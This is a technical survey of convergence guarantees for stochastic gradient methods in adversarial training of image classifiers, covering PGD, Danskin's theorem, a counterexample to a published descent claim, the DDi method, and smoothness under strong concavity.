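# Convergence guarantees for stochastic gradient methods in adversarial training

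## The robust-training objective and what convergence means

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error called the loss is small on average over labelled examples. The resulting network can be accurate on ordinary photographs but fail on adversarial examples, which are altered copies that look the same to a person. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained a small image classifier that labelled 89% of unaltered test images correctly. It labelled none correctly after a ten-step attack that changed each colour value by at most 3% of its range.

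Adversarial training replaces each training input with the most damaging nearby input and fits the weights to the replacements. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds the number of steps such a method takes to reach weights of a stated quality. Both the method and the quality need exact definitions.

### The objective

Write θ for the weights, x for a clean input, x' for a perturbed one, and f(θ, x') for the loss at x' with the correct label of x. With n training examples, the robust loss is

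Φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { f(θ, x'ᵢ) : ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }

and training tries to minimize Φ over θ. The maximum norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the constraint lets every pixel move, each by no more than the radius ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in this min-max form, with an average over the whole data distribution in place of the n examples. They trace the general idea back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

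The formula is appealing because a small maximum loss around an image limits the loss for every allowed perturbation, including ones nobody has tried. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the maximum loss around an image is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability everywhere in the allowed region, so no allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. This reasoning requires the true maximum, but the loss at a perturbation found by an actual attack is only a lower bound on it.

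### The training loop

The inner maximization is the attack problem, and the standard way to approximate its solution is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the PGD attack climbs:

x'ₖ₊₁ = Π( x'ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ f(θ, x'ₖ)) )

Here ∇ₓ f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists the slope of the loss in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any coordinate outside the allowed region back to its edge. Suppose a pixel has value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but Π returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

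Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 (on the 0–255 scale) from a random starting perturbation, and Wang and colleagues with ten. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the same radius and step size as its standard setting. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, also uses this radius and tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, and the most robust of them correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to such bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

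One iteration of SGD with an inner attack goes as follows. Draw a minibatch B, a small random set of training examples. Hold the weights θₜ fixed and run the PGD attack on each example to get a perturbed input x̂ᵢ. Then take one descent step on the weights at those inputs, with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|B|) Σᵢ∈B ∇_θ f(θₜ, x̂ᵢ)

The update treats x̂ᵢ as a constant, although x̂ᵢ depends on θₜ. With a ten-step attack, each weight update requires ten gradients with respect to the input and one with respect to the weights.

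Stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA) has no inner loop. From the current pair (θₜ, x'ₜ), it takes one noisy descent step on the weights and one noisy, projected ascent step on the perturbed inputs, then carries both into the next iteration. Each iteration takes little compute, but x'ₜ may lag behind the worst perturbation for the current weights. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, control this lag by moving the weights much more slowly than the perturbations. When analyzing SGD with an inner attack, one can take the attack error at each step as given, but for SGDA one has to track that error through the whole run.

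### Five definitions

The theorems rest on a handful of conditions. Let F(θ) be any loss to be minimized, robust or not.

F is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the weights:

‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ')‖ ≤ L ‖θ − θ'‖ for all θ, θ'

The norm without a subscript is ordinary Euclidean length. For F(θ) = 3θ², the gradient is 6θ, so L = 6, and moving θ by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.6. In adversarial training, the underlying loss f depends on both the weights and the perturbed input, and its gradients must vary smoothly with both.

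Strong concavity concerns the attack problem. The loss is μ-strongly concave in the perturbed input if, for any two allowed inputs u and v,

f(θ, u) ≤ f(θ, v) + ⟨∇ₓ f(θ, v), u − v⟩ − (μ/2) ‖u − v‖²

Strong concavity means that the loss lies below each of its tangent planes by a margin that grows with the square of the distance from the point of tangency. For example, the function −2u² has μ = 4, and moving 0.5 away from its peak lowers its value by (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5. A strongly concave attack problem has exactly one solution. The condition number κ = L/μ measures how flat the problem is. For example, L = 100 and μ = 4 give κ = 25. Wang and colleagues assume strong concavity for their convergence theorem, but they describe the attack problem for real networks as typically non-concave.

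A stochastic gradient g(θ) is unbiased if its expected value is the true gradient, E[g(θ)] = ∇F(θ). Suppose a training set has two examples whose gradients at some θ are 1 and 3. The true gradient is their average, 2, and the gradient of an example picked uniformly at random is also 2 on average.

The variance is bounded by σ² if

E‖g(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ σ² for every θ

In the two-example case, each draw differs from the true gradient by 1, so the variance at that θ is 1. Requiring the variance bound to hold for every θ is demanding because one constant must cover all the weights that training might visit.

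Weights θ are τ-stationary if ‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ τ. For F(θ) = 3θ² and τ = 0.06, that means |θ| ≤ 0.01. Theorists settle for this modest target because better ones are too hard to guarantee. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) recall in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, for general nonconvex losses, it is intractable to find even an approximate global minimum, or to check whether a given point is a local minimum.

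### The benchmark for ordinary SGD

For a smooth nonconvex loss with no inner maximum, Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved the rate against which the rest of the subject measures itself. Let Δ be the initial loss gap, F at the starting weights minus the lowest value F can take. With unbiased gradients of variance at most σ² and a suitable constant step size, T steps of SGD give

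average of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T + 2σ √(2LΔ/T)

For large T the noise term dominates, so the average squared gradient norm falls like σ√(LΔ/T). Setting that equal to τ² shows that about LΔσ²/τ⁴ stochastic gradients suffice. Ghadimi and Lan write the same rate as 1/ε² because their ε bounds the squared gradient norm. The proof comes with the convergence theorem for SGD with approximate attacks.

If L = 10, σ = 1 and Δ = 2.3, roughly the loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly, then the bound for τ = 0.1 is about 1.8 million steps. Halving τ multiplies that by sixteen because of the fourth power. Without noise, 4,600 steps would be enough for τ = 0.1.

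No method can improve on this order in the worst case. Arjevani and colleagues built losses on which an algorithm must uncover about LΔ/τ² coordinates in sequence, with noise that lets each stochastic gradient reveal the next coordinate with probability of only about τ²/σ². Each coordinate therefore takes about σ²/τ² stochastic gradients to uncover, for a total of about LΔσ²/τ⁴. Some methods need only on the order of τ⁻³ stochastic gradients, but they require the noisy gradients themselves to vary smoothly with the weights. The lower bound also assumes bounded variance. If the variance may grow with the square of the distance, the bound rises to order τ⁻⁶, as *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) shows.

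### Which weights, and with what certainty

The benchmark bounds an average of squared gradient norms over the run, not the gradient norm at the averaged weights. Ghadimi and Lan apply this bound to a single set of weights by returning one iterate (the weights after one of the T steps) chosen at random. With a constant step size the choice is uniform, so the expected squared gradient norm at the returned weights equals the average. Returning the iterate with the smallest gradient would also work in theory, but finding it would require estimating the full gradient at every step.

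In practice people keep the last iterate, or stop when the learning curve flattens. For nonconvex losses the benchmark does not cover that choice, and Drori and Shamir (2019) proved in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* that no comparable bound can. Their counterexample is a smooth S-shaped curve in one variable, flat at height −1/2 to the left of −1, flat at height 1/2 to the right of 1, and with slope 1 at zero. Gradient descent never moves if it starts on either flat part. Its final position depends continuously on where it starts, so for every T, some start in between leaves it exactly at zero, the steepest point of the curve, after T steps. With noise, the same argument works in high enough dimension, because bounded total variance leaves almost no noise along some coordinate. So no finite bound independent of dimension can hold for the last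 iterate or any other fixed, continuous function of the iterates. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) gives last-iterate rates of order 1/√T for convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex in the weights.

A bound in expectation averages over hypothetical repetitions of a training run, but someone training a large model may run it only once. Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee for a single run. The squared gradient norm has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 100 times the bound on its expectation, and because that bound shrinks only like 1/√T, offsetting the factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many steps. Ghadimi and Lan reduce the computation needed by doing several independent runs (eight are enough for a 1% failure probability), estimating the gradient at each output, and keeping the output with the smallest estimated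 gradient norm. The leading term in the amount of computation then grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *High Probability Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, get logarithmic dependence from a single run, but they assume sub-Gaussian noise, whose large deviations are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, and bounded variance alone does not ensure this.

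High-probability guarantees came later for methods that, like SGDA, update both variables in a single loop. *High-probability complexity guarantees for nonconvex minimax problems* (Laguel, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such guarantees for losses that are nonconvex in the minimizing variable and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the maximizing one. This condition is weaker than strong concavity because it requires only that the gradient be large wherever the value is far from its maximum.

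### Small gradient, high loss

Drori and Shamir's curve also shows that a small gradient does not guarantee a low function value. At the point 2, the gradient is exactly zero, so the point is τ-stationary for every τ, but the curve reaches its maximum there.

Something similar happens to real networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small-capacity networks against the PGD attack, training converged to a network that gave every image the same label, even though the same architecture could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. No perturbation can change such a network's output, so if the ten classes are equally common, its robust accuracy (the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under attack) is 10% at any radius. Mądry and colleagues concluded that solving the min-max problem is not enough and that its value must also be small. A small gradient does not imply a small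 loss, so a stationary point of Φ need not be a robust classifier, although Lin and colleagues remark that any such point "corresponds precisely to a robust classifier".

Robust accuracy is also based on how many test images the network classifies correctly under attack, while Φ averages a loss over training images, and one can improve while the other gets worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a network trained with ten-step PGD whose robust test accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the step size, then fell significantly as training continued.

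Even the modest target of stationarity is not guaranteed when Φ replaces F. The standard SGD analysis assumes a smooth loss and unbiased gradients. A maximum of smooth functions can be nonsmooth. For example, the larger of θ and −θ is |θ|, which has no gradient at zero. An attack that stops short of the worst perturbation also gives a gradient at the wrong input, and larger minibatches do not average away this error.

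## Differentiating a worst-case loss

SGD with an inner attack computes the gradient of the loss at an attacked input, treating that input as fixed even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The step reliably lowers Φ only if this gradient has the right relation to the slope of the maximum. John Danskin's 1966 theorem gives this relation. Researchers have relied on it since the early days of adversarial training, sometimes to justify more than it can support.

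### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example with allowed region S, and write φ(θ) = max { f(θ, x') : x' ∈ S } for its worst-case loss. The robust loss Φ is the average of these functions over the training set. Assume that S is compact (closed and bounded, like the box of radius ε), that f is continuous, and that the gradient ∇_θ f(θ, x') exists and varies continuously with both arguments. Let S*(θ) be the set of maximizers, meaning the allowed inputs at which the loss equals φ(θ). Then φ has a slope in every direction d, and

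φ'(θ; d) = max { ⟨d, ∇_θ f(θ, x')⟩ : x' ∈ S*(θ) }

The slope on the left is the one-sided limit of [φ(θ + td) − φ(θ)]/t as t shrinks to zero through positive values. The maximum rises as fast as the fastest-rising loss among those that attain it. The slope of Φ in direction d is the average of the slopes of φ over the training examples.

When the maximizer x* is unique, as strong concavity guarantees, the right-hand side is ⟨d, ∇_θ f(θ, x*)⟩ for every d. So φ is differentiable at θ with gradient ∇_θ f(θ, x*), which is what the training loop computes.

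The first half of the proof shows that φ rises at least as fast as the loss at any maximizer x* at θ, because φ(θ + td) ≥ f(θ + td, x*), with equality at t = 0. The second half uses maximizers at θ + td. By compactness and continuity, these approach S*(θ) as t shrinks to 0, so φ cannot rise faster than the fastest-rising loss among the inputs in S*(θ).

A small example shows why the loop may hold the perturbation fixed when differentiating the loss. Let f(θ, u) = θu − u²/2, with θ and u both between −1 and 1. The maximizer is u = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. Differentiating f with respect to θ with u held fixed gives u, which equals θ at the maximizer. The maximizer moves as θ changes, but the derivative of f with respect to u is zero there, so the movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

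The worst-case loss φ can be differentiable even when several perturbations attain the maximum. If f(θ, u) = θu² and θ is positive, then u = 1 and u = −1 tie, but the gradient with respect to θ is 1 at both, and φ(θ) = θ is smooth there. A kink appears only when tied perturbations have different gradients with respect to the weights.

### The descent claim and its counterexample

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify training on attacked inputs. In Corollary A.2, they state that if the weight gradient is nonzero at an input that maximizes the loss, whether or not that maximizer is unique, then the negative gradient is a descent direction for the worst-case loss, so a small enough step in that direction lowers it.

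Mądry and colleagues set h equal to the gradient at the chosen maximizer. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of φ along h is at least ⟨h, h⟩ = ‖h‖², which is positive, so the worst-case loss rises along h. They conclude that it falls along −h, which would follow if φ were differentiable, but these slopes are one-sided. The slope along −h is the largest value of −⟨h, ∇_θ f(θ, x')⟩ over all the maximizers. The chosen maximizer gives −‖h‖², but another can give a positive value, in which case the loss also rises along −h.

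*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk et al., 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and shows that a descent step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can raise the robust loss at any learning rate. *Mathematics of Data* (2023), a lecture course by Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates the problem with the maximum of θu over u between −1 and 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every u attains the maximum. Choosing u = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that the loss falls as θ decreases from 0, but |θ| rises in both directions.

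In that example, no step could have reduced the loss, since θ = 0 is already the minimum. A case with two weights is more troubling, because a descent direction exists but neither negative gradient is one. Let θ = (a, b), and suppose that two perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0), with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Let the two losses, measured from their common value at that point, be a and −2a + b, so φ is the larger of the two. The table gives the rate at which each loss changes along four directions.

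| Direction of the step | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −g₁ = (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −g₂ = (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| minus the average of g₁ and g₂ = (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Following either gradient raises φ at rate 2, and averaging over the attacks does not fix this here. Because both losses are linear, reducing the step size does not change the signs.

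The last row comes from the convex hull of the two gradients, which is the line segment between them. Points on this segment have the form λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ = (3λ − 2, 1 − λ) for λ between 0 and 1. The squared length (3λ − 2)² + (1 − λ)² is smallest at λ = 0.7, which gives v = (0.1, 0.3). Stepping along −v lowers both losses at rate 0.1.

This works for any set of tied gradients. If v is the shortest vector in their convex hull, then ⟨g, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖² for every gradient g in the set, because otherwise moving slightly from v towards g would give a shorter vector in the hull. So every tied loss falls along −v at a rate of at least ‖v‖², which is 0.1 in the example. If the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order. This happens for |θ| at zero, where the hull is the interval from −1 to 1.

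When f is convex in the weights, the hull is also the subdifferential of φ at θ, the set of slopes of all linear functions that touch φ at θ and never lie above it. The gradient at any maximizer belongs to this set, but its negative is not necessarily a descent direction. *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2020) attributes both membership in the set and descent to Danskin's theorem, but descent requires a further condition, such as a unique maximizer.

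### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest-vector idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The full set of maximizers may be infinite and nobody can list it, so the method works with a finite set of M attacks. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the update as follows, in a version for text classifiers that gets its M attacks from PGD runs with different starting points:

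1. Attack every example in the minibatch M times.
2. For each m from 1 to M, compute the average weight gradient over the minibatch at the m-th set of attacked inputs.
3. Find the nonnegative coefficients, summing to one, whose weighted combination of these M gradients is shortest.
4. Divide that combination by its length and step in the opposite direction.

The third step is a small quadratic problem with M unknowns, so most of the computation goes into the attacks. With M = 10, each update needs ten times as many gradients as an update in the standard loop.

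The finite set brings back some of the original difficulty, because the loss may rise at a maximizer that is missing from it. Latorre and colleagues therefore state conditions under which the computed direction is the steepest descent direction. Minibatches add a complication, because each coefficient in the third step applies to a whole set of attacks, one for each image. The update lowers the average loss when every image receives its first attack and when every image receives its second. But Φ also includes mixed combinations, such as the first attack on one image and the second on another, and the average loss under these can still rise.

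On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi training was more stable than PGD training and that robustness rose faster early on. These gains are for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's signals by their mean and variance over the current minibatch. Most image classifiers use batch normalization and the ReLU activation max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. PGD training still does better on such networks, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. In a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher compared the methods first under the conditions that the theory covers and then with batch normalization, ReLU and momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) added.

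Batch normalization also falls outside the theory because, during training, it makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in the minibatch. The attack problem then no longer splits into a separate maximum for each example.

Experiments on text give another reason to be cautious about gains from DDi. Raina and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it with TextFooler, a program that substitutes words. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% with standard training and 56.5% with DDi, but most of the difference arose because TextFooler could not search effectively against the DDi model. That model assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every prediction, so changing a word barely changed its output and provided no signal to guide the search. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restores the signal without changing any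 predicted class. When Raina and colleagues searched for attacks on the rescaled model and applied them to the original, the original model's accuracy dropped to 18.4%.

They traced the overconfidence to the division by length in the fourth step. This is plausibly because a normalized step keeps its full size even when the gradient has almost vanished, so training keeps inflating the scores. Standard training with normalized gradients and no adversarial examples reached 47.2% under the same attack, and fell to 18.8% after rescaling. DDi without the normalization was no more confident on attacked text than the standard model. These experiments don't settle whether normalization contributed to the CIFAR-10 results, since text attacks search very differently, but a comparison of DDi with PGD should normalize both or neither.

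### Attacks that miss the maximum

Danskin's theorem assumes an exact maximizer, but the PGD attack often stops at a point that isn't one. Mądry and colleagues measured this indirectly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their robust network classified 93.2% of test images correctly against one 40-step PGD run per image, but 90.4% when the attack could restart 20 times. So for close to 3% of the images, a single run missed a perturbation that causes an error and a restart found one.

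The weight gradient at a non-maximizer can point the wrong way even if the attack nearly maximizes the loss. Suppose the worst perturbation has loss 1 + θ and the attack finds another with loss 0.8 − θ. At θ = 0 the attack achieves 80% of the maximum, but its gradient is −1, so a descent step increases both θ and the worst-case loss Φ. How large this bias can get depends on how one measures the attack error, and the convergence theorem for approximate attacks makes this dependence precise.

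The gradient can also vanish. In the earlier example f(θ, u) = θu², with θ positive and u between −1 and 1, if the clean input is u = 0, the slope in u is zero there, so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves. The weight gradient u² is also zero, so training would stop, although the true gradient of φ is 1. Starting from a random perturbation, as Mądry and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the attack pushes any nonzero u to 1 or −1, and both give the correct gradient.

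Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may reach only a local maximum. In that case, they propose applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller region S' around that point, in which it is the global maximum. The gradient step then lowers the loss for an adversary confined to S', provided that the maximizer in S' is unique. This progress is limited because S' can change at every step and the loss may rise elsewhere in the allowed region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is more cautious. It says that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, and it justifies adversarial training by its empirical success against the type of perturbation used in training.

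ReLU networks break a different assumption, that the weight gradient exists and varies continuously. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, meaning zero volume, so training will never land on one. That is reasonable for a point chosen at random, but an attack looks for a maximum, which can lie exactly on a kink. For example, two ReLUs are enough to build the loss −|u − θ|. For θ between −1 and 1, the maximizer is the kink at u = θ, and φ is zero throughout, so its true gradient is also zero. But the weight gradient is 1 if the attack stops at u = θ + 0.001 and −1 if it stops at u = θ − 0.001, so an attack error of 0.001 makes the gradient wrong by 1.

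### Do ties matter in practice?

Under Danskin's assumptions, φ is locally Lipschitz (near any given weights, its value changes at a bounded rate), so it is differentiable except on a set of weights with zero volume. Exact ties with conflicting gradients occur only in that set, and random initial weights will almost surely avoid it. But minimization tends to move the weights towards it. For example, the minimum of |θ| is at its only kink, and more generally, reducing the largest of several losses tends to bring it level with the next largest.

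Even a near tie can make φ rise when the step size is fixed. In the two-weight example, suppose the first loss exceeds the second by 0.15. The maximizer is unique, φ is differentiable, and −g₁ is a descent direction. But a step of size η along −g₁ lowers the first loss by η and raises the second by 2η, so φ falls only if η is less than half the gap between the losses. With η = 0.1, the second loss overtakes the first and φ rises by 0.05.

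There is good evidence that networks have many perturbations with nearly equal losses. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. In a talk, Cevher presents similar measurements as evidence that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. The distances between perturbations were bounded away from zero, and the losses clustered well above the clean loss.

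These measurements compare the inputs and their losses, but the descent claim depends on the weight gradients at those inputs. Losses can be concentrated whether or not those gradients agree. If two distant perturbations of a cat image give gradients that point in roughly the same direction, the tie is as harmless as the one between u = 1 and u = −1. But a step may fail to reduce the worst-case loss when the gradients conflict, as g₁ and g₂ do.

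In actual training, conflicts seldom seem to stop progress, however common they are. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training examples fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cevher, who helped refute the corollary, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

The two-weight example suggests how both can be true. Neither gradient alone is a descent direction at the tie, but alternating between them gives the right combination over time. Suppose the method starts at the tie with η = 0.1 and at every step follows the gradient of whichever loss is larger, choosing g₁ when they are equal. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.2 on the first step and stays at or above its starting value for nine steps. At the tenth it reaches −0.1, the losses tie again, and the cycle repeats from a lower level. The ten steps use g₁ seven times and g₂ three times, matching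 the weights 0.7 and 0.3 that define the shortest vector v, so the method ends exactly where ten steps along −v would have taken it.

Real training has a similar source of alternation. Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in restarting PGD several times per minibatch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Successive passes through the data can therefore find different near-maximizers of the loss for the same image, so many updates together can do some of what DDi does in one. In the example the near-maximizers come up in the right proportions, but nothing guarantees this in real training.

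Their CIFAR-10 loss curve also drops sharply whenever they reduce the step size. Near ties would produce such drops, since shorter steps overshoot less, but ordinary minibatch noise produces them too. To separate the two effects, one would need to attack the same minibatch thoroughly before and after a single update and compare the weight gradients at the perturbations that come closest to maximizing the loss.

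## How strong concavity makes the robust loss smooth

When the worst perturbation is unique, the robust loss has a gradient. The benchmark analysis of SGD also assumes that this gradient changes at a bounded rate. Uniqueness does not ensure this, because a tiny change in the weights can still move the worst perturbation a long way. Strong concavity limits how far it moves.

### The smoothness lemma

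Three constants describe how the gradients of the underlying loss f respond to changes in its arguments. For all weights θ₁ and θ₂ and all allowed inputs u and v,

‖∇_θ f(θ₁, u) − ∇_θ f(θ₂, u)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇_θ f(θ₁, u) − ∇_θ f(θ₁, v)‖ ≤ L_θx ‖u − v‖

‖∇ₓ f(θ₁, u) − ∇ₓ f(θ₂, u)‖ ≤ L_xθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

L_θθ is the ordinary smoothness constant in the weights, with the input held fixed. L_θx limits how much the weight gradient changes when the input moves, and L_xθ limits how much the input gradient changes when the weights move. If f has continuous second derivatives, L_θx and L_xθ bound the same mixed derivatives, so the same constant can be used for both.

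Suppose that f is also μ-strongly concave in the perturbed input over a convex allowed region, such as the box of radius ε. Let x*(θ) be the worst perturbed input at weights θ. The lemma says that

‖x*(θ₁) − x*(θ₂)‖ ≤ (L_xθ/μ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

and that Φ is smooth with constant L = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved it for a general strongly concave maximization, and Wang and colleagues wrote out the proof for the perturbation ball. With u₁ = x*(θ₁) and u₂ = x*(θ₂), it goes as follows:

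1. Write the strong concavity inequality at weights θ₂ twice, once with the tangent plane at u₁ and once with the tangent plane at u₂, and add the two. The loss values cancel, leaving μ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓ f(θ₂, u₁) − ∇ₓ f(θ₂, u₂), u₂ − u₁⟩.
2. Since u₂ maximizes the loss at θ₂, the loss cannot rise to first order from u₂ towards u₁. Dropping the term with ∇ₓ f(θ₂, u₂) therefore cannot make the right-hand side smaller.
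3. Since u₁ maximizes the loss at θ₁, the loss cannot rise to first order from u₁ towards u₂ at those weights. Subtracting ⟨∇ₓ f(θ₁, u₁), u₂ − u₁⟩ therefore cannot make the right-hand side smaller either. This gives μ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓ f(θ₂, u₁) − ∇ₓ f(θ₁, u₁), u₂ − u₁⟩.
4. The two gradients now differ only in the weights, so the right-hand side is at most L_xθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ‖u₁ − u₂‖. Dividing by μ‖u₁ − u₂‖ gives the bound on the movement of the maximizer.

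By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of one example's worst-case loss is ∇_θ f(θ, x*(θ)). When the weights change from θ₁ to θ₂, the worst-case input changes from u₁ to u₂. The change in input changes the gradient by at most L_θx (L_xθ/μ) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, and the change in weights changes it by at most L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Adding the two coefficients of ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ gives the lemma's constant, which also holds for the average loss over the training examples.

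Lin and colleagues state the lemma with a single constant ℓ for all the gradients of f. The worst perturbation then moves at most κ = ℓ/μ times as fast as the weights, and Φ is smooth with constant ℓ + κℓ. In the earlier example with ℓ = 100 and κ = 25, the constant is 2,600, 26 times that of the underlying loss. The number of steps in the benchmark for SGD is proportional to this constant, so a flat attack problem (small μ) weakens the convergence theorem for SGD with approximate attacks.

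### From a parabola to a kink

The lemma's constant cannot be improved in general. One example is f(θ, x') = θx' − (μ/2)x'², with a single weight θ and a clean input at 0. With no limit on x', the maximizer is x* = θ/μ and the robust loss is Φ(θ) = θ²/(2μ). Since L_θθ = 0 and L_θx = L_xθ = 1, the lemma gives L = 1/μ. The gradient of Φ is θ/μ, which changes at a rate of exactly 1/μ.

Now require |x'| ≤ ε. While |θ| ≤ με, the maximizer θ/μ is allowed and nothing changes. Beyond that, the maximizer stays at the edge of the region, and

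Φ(θ) = θ²/(2μ) if |θ| ≤ με, and Φ(θ) = ε|θ| − με²/2 otherwise.

This is a Huber function, a parabola near zero that continues as a straight line on each side. Its slope rises from −ε to ε as θ goes from −με to με. With ε = 0.1 and μ = 1, this happens between −0.1 and 0.1, and the smoothness constant is 1. With μ = 0.01, the same change in slope happens between −0.001 and 0.001, and the constant is 100. As μ goes to 0, Φ tends to ε|θ|, which has a kink at zero.

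The slope jumps by 2ε at the kink, and a more general bound explains this. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) drops strong concavity and assumes only that f is smooth. It shows that the gradient of Φ then changes by at most L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx between weights θ₁ and θ₂, where L_θx measures changes in the input using the norm that defines the ball. The second term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the gradient may jump. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for attacks that change only a few pixels.

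### Making the attack problem concave with a penalty

The assumption of Wang and colleagues is that f is μ-strongly concave on the whole ball around every training example, with the same μ throughout. Sinha and colleagues change the attack problem so that strong concavity follows from smoothness. They remove the ball and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the perturbation:

φ_γ(θ; x) = max over x' of { f(θ, x') − γ c(x', x) }, for example with c(x', x) = ½‖x' − x‖²

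Suppose the input gradient ∇ₓ f changes at most L_xx times as fast as the input. Then f curves upward at a rate of at most L_xx in any direction, while the penalty term curves downward at rate γ in every direction. If γ exceeds L_xx, their sum is strongly concave with μ = γ − L_xx, and by the lemma φ_γ has smoothness constant L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/(γ − L_xx). If all four constants of f are 100, this smoothness constant is 200 for γ = 200, 1,100 for γ = 110, and 10,100 for γ = 101.

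The penalty comes from a version of the problem in which the adversary perturbs the whole data distribution. The Wasserstein cost W_c(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of turning the distribution P₀ into P by moving probability from place to place, when moving it from x to x' costs c(x', x) per unit. A budget ρ on this cost limits only the average. The adversary may move one image far and leave another alone, whereas the ball sets the same limit for every image. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem that connects the budget to the penalty:

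max { E_P[f] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[φ_γ] }

The expectation on the right is over P₀. Solving the left-hand problem for a chosen ρ is intractable for deep networks, so they fix γ and accept whatever robustness results. Their method and the model it trains are both called WRM. Lin and colleagues used this problem, which is strongly concave when γ is large enough, to compare gradient descent-ascent with a method that takes 20 ascent steps per weight update.

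A larger γ gives less robustness because it penalizes distance from x more heavily. At the maximizer x*, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so x* − x = ∇ₓ f(θ, x*)/γ. If the input gradient stays roughly the same, doubling γ halves the perturbation. The worked example without a constraint is this method applied to the linear loss θx', with γ in place of μ. Its perturbation θ/γ and its robust loss θ²/(2γ) both shrink as γ grows. Since γ must exceed L_xx, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than ‖∇ₓ f‖/L_xx, which may be very small for a network whose loss curves sharply.

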